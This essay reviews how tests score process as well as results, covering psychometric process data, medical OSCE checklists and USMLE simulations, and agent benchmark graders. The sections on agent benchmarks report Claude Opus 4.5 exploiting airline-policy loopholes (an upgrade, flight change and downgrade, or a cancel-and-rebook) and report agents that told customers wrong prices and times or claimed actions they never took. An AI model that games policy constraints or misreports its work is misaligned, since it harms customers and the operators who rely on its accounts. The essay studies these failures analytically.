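The new ability estimate is the average of the second prediction over all items. Because the first step uses behaviour on other items, a habit that happens to accompany success on one item gets little weight unless it also predicts success on others.

Three assumptions support the method:

- **Monotonicity.** The average estimate from a single item rises with true ability. The estimate may be very noisy, and even biased, as long as this holds.
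- **Local independence.** Among people of equal ability, the score on one item is unrelated to behaviour on the others. Some people double-click where others click once, for example, and this must not affect their scores once ability is equal.
- **A single summary.** The features follow a statistical distribution (of the exponential family) in which one number captures everything they reveal about ability.

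Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove first that *T* is such a number. Statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. They then prove that

E[(new estimate − *θ*)² | *θ*] ≤ E[(old estimate − *θ*)² | *θ*] for every ability *θ*.

The new estimate's average squared error is never larger than the old one's at any level of ability. The proof uses the Rao–Blackwell theorem. Among people with the same *T* and the same score on item *j*, the old estimates still differ, but *T* already contains all the information about ability in their behaviour, so the remaining differences are noise. Replacing each old estimate with the group's average removes that noise without changing the expected value. Averaging the results over the items can't increase the error.

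The theorem assumes exact predictions in both steps, but in practice researchers estimate them from a sample. In simulations with 200 or 500 people, the new estimate sometimes had the larger error. With 2,000 people and three items, it was consistently better, and in some runs the rank correlation between estimated and true ability rose from about 0.45 to over 0.60. These simulations can't show whether real tests meet the assumptions, because the simulated people's actions depended only on their ability and chance.

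The evidence from real people comes from 2,304 adults in five PIAAC countries who attempted all 14 tasks. Their true ability is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues split the tasks at random into two sets of seven. They estimated ability from one set, with and without process data, and used the answers to the other set as the standard. They repeated this for 50 different splits. Two tasks with process data predicted performance on the other set about as well as five tasks without it. Four tasks with process data did at least as well as all seven without it. For the people whose two estimates differed most, the estimate with process data was much closer to the standard.

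They also read the logs of the 20 people with the largest disagreements. The method had raised the scores of people who prepared the right email but never pressed "send", or who sorted messages correctly in the wrong folder. These mistakes are like the wrong date in Run D. It had lowered the scores of people who succeeded slowly, such as those who typed a long list of recipients by hand instead of using "reply to all", or who read every row of a spreadsheet instead of searching or sorting it.

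### Behaviour that predicts success but is not part of the skill

Someone who typed the recipients by hand still got the email to the right people, so lowering their score is harder to justify than raising the score of someone who forgot to press "send". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the score may be controversial, but defend it because people who used efficient strategies tended to score higher on other tasks. Their defence is reasonable for this survey, because the skill it measures includes familiarity with digital tools. In a reasoning test that merely used an email program, an efficient strategy would also predict success on other tasks in that program, but it would be irrelevant to reasoning. This is an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

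Splitting the tasks into two sets would not reveal the problem. If experience with email programs raises scores in both sets, process data that reflect this experience will improve the prediction from one set to the other, whatever the test is supposed to measure. Such an effect would violate the assumption of local independence, but Zhang and colleagues say they have no practical way to check their assumptions from the data. They have shown that the scores become more reliable, meaning more consistent, and they treat validity as a separate question.

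Behaviour can also reflect a person's background more than their ability. Han and colleagues describe an international reading test in which people from two Asian countries typically read the questions before the passage, while those from two European countries read the passage first. Reading order was not significantly related to performance, so a path score that rewarded one order would have penalised people from the other countries for a harmless habit. Process data can help remove such unfairness. Hwangbo and colleagues use them to find tasks on which people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of success, and to adjust for behaviour that explains the difference but is unrelated to the skill being tested.

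Scoring the process may also change it. In the PIAAC analysis, choosing "reply to all" was informative because people had no reason to do it except that it saved time. If examiners announced that it raised the score, people could learn to use it without getting better at the other tasks. Zhang and colleagues ask whether test-takers should be told that their methods count, but they did not measure how people would respond. Keeping the rule secret preserves the evidence for a while, but it means marking people on something they didn't know mattered. PISA's music-player task avoided that objection by asking students to use as few clicks as possible. The ticket task asked only for the cheapest ticket, and a student who knew that comparing prices earned a mark could have opened the second screen without reading the price.

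## Checklists of expected actions in medical examinations

Medical schools have scored candidates' actions against lists of expected steps for decades, and they have tried this scoring on experienced doctors as well as students. This makes medicine a useful test of path scoring, which should give good marks to people who do the job well.

The usual format is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and carry out a short task at each. Many stations use a standardized patient, a person trained to present the same case to every candidate. The examiner can tick each expected action on a checklist as the candidate does it, or give a global rating, which scores the whole performance or broad parts of it on a scale. The score on a yes-or-no checklist with equal marks for each action is calculated in the same way as recall for an agent, so it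 ignores the order of the actions and any extra ones.

According to Chumley's 2008 commentary, *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, checklists usually come from a panel of experts, from the case writers, or from experts revising the writers' draft. Experts differ so much in what they would ask the same patient that the list keeps only the items they all accept, such as when the symptoms started and what medicines the patient takes. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* adds that doctors often disagree about how much weight each item should get, particularly for physical examinations, where opinions depend partly on where a doctor trained.

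### Experienced doctors with low checklist scores

The best-known evidence against checklists comes from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). The study compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placements), 14 family practice residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews with standardized patients presenting psychiatric problems. The practising physicians scored higher than the others on the global ratings but lower on the checklists.

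The proposed explanation is that experts need fewer steps. They can tell from early answers which diagnoses remain plausible, so they skip questions that could no longer change their minds. A student who cannot tell which questions matter can still get the marks by asking all of them. Chumley gives the example of two students who ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. Both get the same checklist marks, although a doctor watching them would notice the difference.

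In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues looked for this difference in videotapes. They used the same design, with 14 people at each level and two interviews each, and coded everything the participants said. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts'. All groups averaged over 90 utterances per interview, so the gap amounts to about eight questions in 90 utterances. Experts spent about a third of the interview on things that earn no credit on a list of questions, including summarizing, giving information and expressing empathy. But only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and Hodges and colleagues found the other patterns too subtle to count and classify. The explanation is plausible, but these tapes give it only modest support.

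Reading the 1999 result as evidence that checklists penalise good doctors assumes that the experienced doctors were better. Their higher global ratings suggest they were, but those ratings record an examiner's overall impression, which a confident manner can influence. Some of the questions the experienced doctors left out may also have been ones that busy doctors fall out of the habit of asking but should still ask.

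### Larger studies

Later research is more favorable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 simulation studies, with 1,819 trainees, that used both methods. In the 16 studies that reported a correlation between the two scores, the average was 0.76, so each score accounted for about 58% of the variation in the other. The methods differed in reliability mainly in how consistent their scores were across items and stations.

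| Average reliability | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between items on one scale | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Global ratings look better on the last two rows, but part of that advantage may come from how examiners fill in the forms. An examiner with a good impression of a candidate may give high marks on every item, which makes the item scores consistent without adding information. Examiners also used the same global scale at nearly every station, while each station had its own checklist. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater completed both the checklist and the global scale, which probably raised the correlation between them.

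Most studies found that checklists and global ratings distinguished trainees at different levels about equally well. In the other studies, global ratings usually did better.

Wood and Pugh returned to the question in 2019, using three sittings of a nine-station examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training at 13 of the 27 stations. At only one station did the global rating rise while the checklist score did not. The study shows that the 1999 result, which came from just two psychiatry stations, is a poor general rule. But the other 13 stations fit neither pattern, so the study doesn't show that the two scales are interchangeable.

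Checklists can still perform poorly. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and global ratings for 144 residents on an emergency-care course. The checklist was also the least reliable of the three formats tested.

### What the lists contained

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who took the tests. Hodges and colleagues compared students and residents with practising doctors. Wood and Pugh compared residents with one another, and the review by Ilgen and colleagues covered trainees. Checklist scores could rise throughout training, as people learn what to ask, and then fall as they learn what they can leave out. None of the larger studies rules out this pattern.

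The tasks differed too. Nearly all the studies in the review tested technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy, and Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of task. Chumley wants examiners to abandon or rethink checklists for diagnostic interviews, but considers them ideal for a procedure that people should carry out the same way every time, such as starting an intravenous line. An experienced doctor has no good reason to skip a step in such a procedure.

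The format of the items may also matter. Ilgen and colleagues counted only yes-or-no lists as checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed heart scans and were scored on a checklist with a five-point scale for each item. Both the checklist and the global rating distinguished levels of expertise, and the researchers suggest that the graded items are one reason for this result.

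Some parts of a checklist can reflect training more than others. In *High-Fidelity Simulation to Evaluate Diagnostic Reasoning Reveals Failure to Detect Viral Encephalitis*, examiners counted the critical actions participants took in a simulated case of a brain infection. The average total rose from 10.8 at the lowest of four training levels to 18.2 at the highest, but the subtotal for diagnostic tests rose only from 4.5 to 5.5, which was not statistically significant. A checklist of only those tests would have suggested that checklist scores barely depend on training.

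*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways of choosing checklist items. A thoroughness checklist includes everything a careful doctor might do, while a clinically discriminating one includes only the items that help to distinguish between the competing diagnoses. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores from discriminating lists generalised better.

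Suppose a thoroughness checklist has ten items, of which four discriminate between the likely diagnoses. A thorough student completes nine items but misses one of the four. An experienced doctor completes all four and only two of the others. The ranking depends on the marking scheme:

| Marking scheme | Thorough student | Experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items, one mark each | 0.90 | 0.60 |
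| Discriminating items worth 3 marks, others 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Discriminating items worth 5 marks, others 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Only the four discriminating items | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If each discriminating item is worth *w* marks, the student scores 3*w* + 6 and the doctor 4*w* + 2, so the doctor scores higher only when *w* is greater than 4. Modest weights would not correct a list that contains many optional items. Removing those items works better here, though a shorter list is also less likely to detect a real omission.

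Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, measured the effect of item weights in a real final-year examination with 13 stations and about 260 candidates. The examination's checklists gave up to four marks for an important item, such as recognising the strain on a patient's carer, and two for adequate hand hygiene. Rescoring every item as 0 or 1 changed the decision for eight candidates (3%). Five now met the standard, and three no longer did.

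Homer and colleagues estimate that this was about 30% of the borderline candidates, assuming the borderline group is the tenth of the class nearest the pass mark. Their comparison changed more than the weights, because partly completed items that had earned some credit now usually earned none. The weighted scores were slightly more reliable (0.69 against 0.68) and agreed a little better with the examiners' global grades. Weighting therefore made little difference to the class as a whole but a large difference to borderline candidates.

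The same choice arises in the flight example. If the customer gives the exact flight number, a competent agent can skip `search_flights`, and its recall against the four-call reference falls to 0.75. Run C, which skips the identity check, also scores 0.75. Recall can't measure competence here until the developer has decided which calls every good run needs. An experienced agent still needs to make the identity check, because the airline requires it even when the agent has no reason for suspicion.

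### Simulated patients in American licensing

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) scores actions in much more detail. Its last part, Step 3, which doctors take before they may practise unsupervised, includes patients simulated by software. According to USMLE's guide for candidates, *Computer-based Case Simulations*, candidates type orders for tests, treatments or consultations in their own words, then move a simulated clock forward to see the results. The patient's condition changes with the illness and the treatment.

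Necessary actions earn credit, and unnecessary ones lower the score if they carry more risk. A correct action can earn nothing if it comes too late or in the wrong order. In one practice case, a 65-year-old man has a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and interferes with the heart. The doctor must immediately release the air with a needle, then order a chest tube.

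| Action | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Releasing the air as soon as the examination shows the problem | Raises it |
| Chest X-ray after the tube is in, to confirm its position | Raises it |
| Chest X-ray before the patient is stable | Lowers it if it might delay treatment |
| CT scan before the lung has re-expanded | Lowers it |
| Painkillers or a complete blood count | None |

A list of action names is not enough because the same order, such as the X-ray, can help or harm depending on when the agent places it. Precision falls with every extra call, but here a harmless extra call, as in the last row, does not lower the score.

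The scoring also allows alternatives. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, candidates can use any of six kinds of chest imaging to find the tear, and then either order one of several operations or call in a surgeon. These alternatives resemble the branches of a tutoring system's behaviour graph. For other conditions, the order matters. A patient with diabetes and a severe infection needs a blood culture before antibiotics, and a candidate who gives the antibiotics first loses marks.

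Until 2019, candidates also typed in a final diagnosis. It never counted towards the score, according to *Final Diagnosis Screen Removed from USMLE Step 3 CCS Cases*, a notice from ECFMG, the body that certifies foreign-trained doctors. A candidate could therefore name the right disease and still score badly for managing it dangerously.

Writing the scoring key took several rounds. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* (Julian, 1990) describes field tests of an early version that recognised 3,000 actions and gave partial credit for timing and sequence. A committee worked through each case as if taking the exam, then used a Rasch analysis to find items that were unexpectedly hard or did not fit the rest. Sometimes the key was at fault, for example when it required two actions in sequence but the high scorers had ordered both at once.

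The committee also reviewed actions that nobody had anticipated and considered adding them to the key, usually as risks to avoid. Agent developers could similarly look for required steps that otherwise successful runs often miss. This check can miss a bad requirement because the key partly determines who scores highly. If the requirement has already lowered the best candidates' rankings, their disagreement with it is harder to see.

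### From expert ratings to rules

A key says which actions matter, but the software still has to turn a candidate's record into a number. Margolis and Clauser (2020) describe how the licensing examination moved from regression models to rules. Under the regression method, doctors first rate a sample of candidates' records. The software then predicts each rating with a formula such as

predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ,

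where each *x* describes something in the record, for example whether the candidate ordered an essential treatment or how many risky actions they took. The software picks the weights *b* that bring the predictions as close as possible to the doctors' ratings, and then applies the formula to everyone else. Nobody has to guess how much a late treatment should cost, because the weight comes from how the doctors rated records that contained one.

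In rule-based scoring, experts write the criteria themselves. For example, they might require the needle treatment within a certain time and before any scan for full credit. Rules are easier to defend to a candidate who fails, because a regression can give weight to a habit that good candidates happen to share even if it does nothing for the patient. Process data similarly lowered the scores of people who typed a list of email recipients by hand. But writing rules requires experts to foresee combinations of actions that they could otherwise have judged when they saw them.

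Examiners can also fit a separate formula to each case or use one generic formula for all cases. *Comparison of Automated Scoring Methods for a Computerized Performance Assessment* compares five strategies across both kinds, all based on expert judgements, and finds that each trades off efficiency, reliability and validity differently. A generic formula doesn't require new ratings for every case, but it is less able to reflect what matters for a particular patient.

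In live examinations between 1999 and 2004, the regression models matched the doctors' ratings somewhat better than they had in earlier trials. The ratings were less reliable than in the trials, although their reliability improved over the period. Unreliable ratings limit how closely any score can match them. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.81, even a score that captured everything the raters had in common would correlate with them at only about 0.9, the square root of 0.81. A model that matches the ratings closely also reproduces the raters' mistakes. If they undervalue an unusual but sound treatment, the model will too.

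### Scores and later conduct

Doctors' later careers provide evidence that doesn't depend on the raters. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores…* (2022) followed 275,392 board-certified physicians who passed Step 3 between 2000 and 2017. It examined whether their scores were associated with later discipline by a state medical board, controlling for their scores on other parts of the licensing examination and for differences between states and specialties.

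Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on the simulation had 11% lower odds of disciplinary action. If boards disciplined 100 of every 10,000 doctors with average scores, they would discipline about 89 of every 10,000 with the higher score. The odds were 17% lower for the same difference on the multiple-choice part of Step 3, which records only answers, and 23% lower for the total score.

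The simulations therefore measure something related to conduct in practice, but these figures are no evidence that scoring a doctor's actions predicts that conduct better than scoring answers. Noise may explain some of the difference. In Julian's field tests, scores on any two cases correlated at only 0.35 on average, so it took eight cases to reach a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80, and a noisy score predicts less well than an accurate measure of the same skill. The sample also leaves out everyone who failed Step 3 or never became board-certified, which probably makes both parts of the examination look less predictive than they are.

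## Valid solutions the grader did not expect

When candidates in the medical licensing examination did something the scoring key did not cover, a committee could discuss it. An agent's grader is usually a program, and whether it accepts an unforeseen solution depends on how the developer wrote the reference. In the best-known example, from the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, found a way to move a customer's flight when the reference solution was to refuse.

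### The basic economy ticket

The customer has a basic economy ticket and wants to fly two days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* prints the model's reasoning, which has four steps:

1. The policy does not allow flight changes on a basic economy ticket.
2. It does say that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights".
3. It allows flight changes on tickets in the higher cabins.
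4. The agent can therefore upgrade the customer first, for a higher fare, and then move the flights.

Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model, adds that the agent could move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. It also describes a second route, in which the model cancelled the reservation and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The model used such routes without being told to, as did several versions of it during development.

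Both routes lowered its score. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version Anthropic had corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the difference.

### Creative solution or loophole

Anthropic has described the same behaviour in different ways. The launch announcement calls the upgrade route "legitimate", but adds that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking. The system card says the route leads to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. In its January 2026 article on testing agents, Anthropic calls it a loophole but also a better solution for the user.

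This solution can be called creative because the policy permits each step and the airline collects the higher fare. The customer ends up paying for the same right to change flights as someone who bought the more expensive ticket at the start. The objection is that airlines sell basic economy cheaply because it is inflexible. If the agent moves the customer back to basic economy afterwards and the airline refunds the difference, the customer has changed the flights without paying the higher fare. The upgrade alone therefore seems much easier to defend than the upgrade followed by a downgrade.

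Cancelling and rebooking is harder to classify. Cuadron and colleagues, who corrected the answer keys for the same fictional airline, read its policy as recommending this when a basic economy ticket can't be changed, and one of their corrected keys replaces a direct change with a cancellation and a new booking. But the policy also limits who may cancel, for example to customers who booked within the past 24 hours or have insurance. An agent that ignored those limits would break the rules, even if the new booking helped the customer.

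A path score or an outcome check can't settle whether an unexpected solution is valid, because each compares the run with an answer chosen in advance. For example, the reference path for a refusal might consist of looking up the customer and the reservation, but the agent makes both lookups, upgrades the cabin and then changes the flights.

| Grader | Verdict on the upgrade route |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference path | Fail |
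| In-order match | Pass |
| F1 | 0.67 |
| Comparison with an unchanged database | Fail |
| Constraint: no flight change while the ticket is basic economy | Pass |
| Constraint: no flight change if the customer bought basic economy | Fail |

The in-order pass means little, since an agent that broke the rule would also pass. That agent would get a higher F1, 0.80, because it makes one extra call instead of two. The database comparison has a similar weakness, because if the agent upgrades, changes the flights and downgrades again, the reservation looks the same as if it had simply made the forbidden change, apart from any record of the payments. A developer could rewrite the expected database to include the upgrade, but then an agent that refused would fail. Each of the two constraints corresponds to one reading of the policy, so a developer has to decide which reading is correct before choosing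 between them.

An unexpected solution can be called creative if the people responsible for the rule would accept it once they saw it, and a loophole if they would rewrite the rule to stop it. Benefit to the customer can't settle which it is, because customers would also benefit from refunds they aren't owed. Here the airline is fictional, so there is nobody to ask. When Anthropic tried a more explicit policy, with the stated aim of preventing every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been exploiting an ambiguity and would follow a stated purpose, but it doesn't establish what the original policy was for.

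Anthropic's article also recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The flight task probably fails that standard under either reading. The system card advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

### Advice against fixed sequences

Anthropic argues that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle and penalize creativity, but it does not object to requiring particular calls. Its sample grader for a refund task lists `verify_identity`, `process_refund` with an amount of at most $100, and `send_confirmation`, and also checks the final records and the quality of the conversation. Like any-order match, such a list would pass Run B and fail Run C.

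In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend different checks for simple and complex tasks. For a simple task with one best solution, they recommend a strict check on a single action. In their example, an agent that answers a question about today's weather must have searched the web, because an answer from memory would be a guess. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a rigid sequence, since a model may take an unexpected but correct path. They suggest asking a model judge whether the steps solved the problem and were safe. This still grades the process, but it does not require the steps to resemble a reference.

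The advice is based on experience, and neither company reports an experiment comparing these ways of grading. There is some evidence that agents that depart from the usual route do worse.

### Evidence that deviation predicts failure

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use office, web and software tools. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee found 515 pairs of one model and one task where some of the three runs succeeded and others failed, and 488 of these pairs had enough data to analyse.

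The consensus tool set for a task, *C*, contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. If *T* is the set of tools an agent used in one run, its adherence is the Jaccard similarity

*A* = |*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. If the consensus has four tools and the agent uses all four plus two others, *A* is 4/6, or 0.67. Order, arguments and repeated calls make no difference. To avoid comparing a run with itself, Lee built each consensus only from the successful runs of other model families.

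Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that runs with adherence higher by this amount are 5.3 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference remained after several checks, including one for run length. The results were weaker for measures that considered order, so even this evidence offers little support for requiring a fixed sequence.

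Lee also claims that deviation causes failure. Lee argues that the model and the task stay the same within each pair, so only random sampling of the model's output can explain why one run succeeds and another fails. That is true, but sampling affects much more than the choice of tools. A model may happen to misread a spreadsheet, and that mistake may lead it both to use unusual tools and to give a wrong answer. Lee acknowledges that the data cannot rule out a hidden cause of this kind.

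Failure can also cause low adherence. In Lee's example, the agent has to create a file, and the consensus set contains a tool that fetches data, one that writes the file and one that marks the task as finished. The failed run matches the successful one for five steps, then keeps fetching web pages and never writes the file. It lacks two of the three consensus tools largely because it never finished.

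The timing of the difference fits this explanation. Lee found no statistically significant gap in adherence halfway through the runs. The gap was 0.015 at the three-quarter mark and 0.039 at the end, so more than half of it appeared in the last quarter. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, and notes that one call outside the consensus makes the next call more likely to be outside it too, by 22.7 percentage points. But a valid alternative route that needs several unusual tools in a row would show the same clustering. Successful runs showed it almost as strongly as failed ones (20.7 points compared with 24.7).

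An experiment could separate these explanations by steering some runs back towards the consensus tools partway through and leaving others alone. Lee proposes such an experiment but has not run it. The estimate that restarting the least adherent third of runs would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7% is a prediction from the same data, not an experimental result.

### What an average says about one run

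That prediction also shows that adherence would work poorly as a grade. About 49% of all runs in the mixed pairs succeeded, and the least adherent third did only slightly worse, at 44.9%. A grader that failed this third would reject roughly three in ten of the successful runs. Unusual starts did no detectable harm either, since agents succeeded 51.3% of the time when they started with a different tool than in their other runs of the task.

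The average can be positive even if some deviations are improvements. Most departures from the usual route may be mistakes, such as repeated searches in the wrong place, while a few are better solutions. Suppose six of ten successful runs search for a document, read it and write a summary, while the other four get the text from a database and write the summary. The consensus is "search, read, write". A successful run that uses the database has an adherence of 0.25, while a run that follows the consensus but writes a wrong summary has an adherence of 1. Lee notes that the measure is weaker for tasks with several good strategies.

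In the τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, extra or missing writes predicted failure much better than extra or missing reads. Low adherence to the reference path is therefore a poor reason to fail a run, but it is a good reason to read through it, particularly if the agent made unexpected changes.

Any errors in Toolathlon's automatic checks also affect Lee's results. If those checks sometimes reject a correct result because the agent produced it in an unusual way, deviation will look more harmful than it is.

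### How often graders reject valid work

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The reviewers judged that 10.7% were valid solutions and that another 4.7% came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Valid solutions | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
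| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the answer matching rejected the list. OSWorld's checks on the state of the computer missed valid alternative solutions. WorkArena's checks on records and fields in business software had no detected errors, but with only 24 runs, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

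These figures are shares of failed runs, so they understate how often the grader rejects a weak agent's valid solutions. If 10.7% of an agent's failed runs are actually valid and all its passes are deserved, the grader rejects about 10% of its valid solutions when the agent passes half its runs, and about 30% when it passes a fifth.

The verdicts took a lot of work. Two language models labelled all 150 runs and disagreed on 74, either about whether the failure was real or about what kind it was. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 of the others without seeing the models' answers. OpenAI's audits of coding tests also took a lot of work. OpenAI reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's automated pipeline flagged 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249.

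### Widening the reference after review

A review of rejected runs is most useful if it changes the reference. Cuadron and colleagues replaced the single reference action sequence in some τ-bench tasks with a list of acceptable ones. One list has the same updates to flights, passengers and bags in three different orders. Another includes versions of a new booking with zero, three, six or nine bags. Such lists cover only the alternatives somebody has already noticed. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the latest version of the benchmark, includes fixes from Anthropic and from an audit at Amazon, where Cuadron's team works.

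During the construction of *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, each task's contributor reads three attempts by GPT-6 Astra, successful or not, and explains any failure. A second reviewer checks the explanation against the run and its output files. This review guards against contributors' incentive to keep pass rates low, which may lead them to write grading criteria that would fail even a human expert's correct solution.

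Matching answers from failed runs can also expose a bad reference. During the audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the stored answer. The stored answer included a scale factor that was missing from the instructions. Running the reference program through its own grader could not have revealed this, because that only compares the program's output with itself. The researchers therefore added a test that solves each case by following the instructions exactly and measures how far the result is from the stored answer.

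*GameEngineBench* (2026) tests coding agents on a networked game engine. Its developers inspected failures from preliminary runs, revised the tests and instructions, and then froze the tests so that later results would be comparable. The tests check required behaviour and do not compare the code with the reference solution. But the preliminary runs came from the same eleven agent configurations that the benchmark later scored, so another agent could still find a valid solution that the revised tests reject.

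If reviewers check only failures, each correction can raise scores while undeserved passes go unnoticed. GameEngineBench also graded deliberately broken copies of the reference solutions to measure how many the tests would catch.

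## Correct results reached by bad routes

Researchers have also found faults in many runs that passed. The published counts are hard to compare because they mix four kinds of fault, and a run can have one kind without the others.

| Fault | Meaning | How it could look in the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | The agent did or said something the policy forbids | It changes the booking without the identity check, as in Run C |
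| Luck | The same way of working would often fail on another attempt | It guesses which of the customer's two bookings to move and happens to be right |
| Inefficiency | The agent wasted steps, time or money | It opens the same booking ten times before changing it |
| Shortcut | The method works here but would fail on similar tasks | It recalls the flight number from a published answer key |

A grader can find a rule violation by checking one run against the policy. One run may also suggest that the agent got lucky or took a shortcut, but confirming this usually requires seeing how the agent does on other attempts and other tasks.

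### Comparing what the agent said with what it did

In March 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method mainly for finding rule violations in runs that passed a benchmark. A list of tool calls shows whether the agent used the right tools, but not whether it told the customer the truth. The method therefore treats messages to the customer as a third kind of action, alongside reads and writes, and makes four comparisons.

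| Check | What it compares | A failure from τ-bench's airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Changing a trip's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | Describing a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does and its tool calls | Agreeing to transfer the customer and never doing so |
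| Data faithfulness | The tools' replies and what the agent reports | Stating a total of $282 when the prices came to $542 |

Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. The judge is GPT-5, which reads the policy, the expected solution and the whole conversation, then gives each check a 1 or a 0. If *U* is the benchmark's own pass-or-fail grade and *I*₁ to *I*₆ are the six checks, the stricter grade is

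*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅ × *I*₆.

If a run passes the benchmark but scores 0 on any of the six checks, Cao and colleagues call it a "corrupt success" and don't count it as a success.

They tested three models on τ-bench, which grades mainly by comparing databases, and ran every task four times.

| Model and domain | Success rate | After the six checks | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
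| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral and Kimi swap ranks. Mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain this, since people reviewed 150 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 89%. If a tenth of the voided successes should have counted, Mistral's rate would rise to about 0.21 and Kimi's to about 0.30, so Kimi would still rank higher.

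The share of tasks solved on all four attempts fell further. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, it fell from 58% by the benchmark's grade to 24% when every attempt also had to pass the six checks. For the other two models, it fell to 6% or less in both domains.

Some of this drop comes from the number of checks. If failures were independent, an agent that passed each of the six checks in 95% of its successful runs would keep only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of its successes. GPT-5's result is close to that. It usually does well on each check, but 27% of its successes were corrupt.

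### What counts as a violation

Some of the voided successes would have caused real trouble. Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement and then charged him $209. The run passed because his final booking matched the answer key. Kimi told another customer that a flight left at 5 PM, although the tool had returned 11 PM. GPT-5 passed a complaint to a human colleague with a note that the customer was a Gold member, although it had looked up her profile and found that she was a regular member.

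Other violations are much milder. Kimi lost one success for saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified without mentioning that the cabin can be upgraded. Opus 4.5's upgrade route relied on the clause that allows this, so on the airline's stricter reading, Kimi's answer was close to what the airline wanted. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats every violation as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk.

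A similar tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a partial score instead. It gave 85 out of 100 to one run that had earned full marks on τ²-bench, in part because the agent did not look up the reservation again after cancelling it. The tool's predicted plan included that step, but many people would consider it optional.

Misstatements also make up a large part of the total. In the airline tasks, 13 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes failed the policy compliance check, as did 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63. Each model attempted 50 tasks four times, and the three succeeded in about 120, 96 and 80 attempts respectively. If only policy violations counted, roughly 11%, 15% and 29% of these successes would be faulty, instead of 27%, 38% and 78%. Even these lower figures include forbidden offers and unnecessary transfers to human staff, as well as forbidden changes to bookings.

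Misstatements are worth counting, since a customer who hears the wrong departure time may plan a day around it. But most of these cases were nothing like an agent bypassing a security check, which is what a reader may picture when they see "corrupt success".

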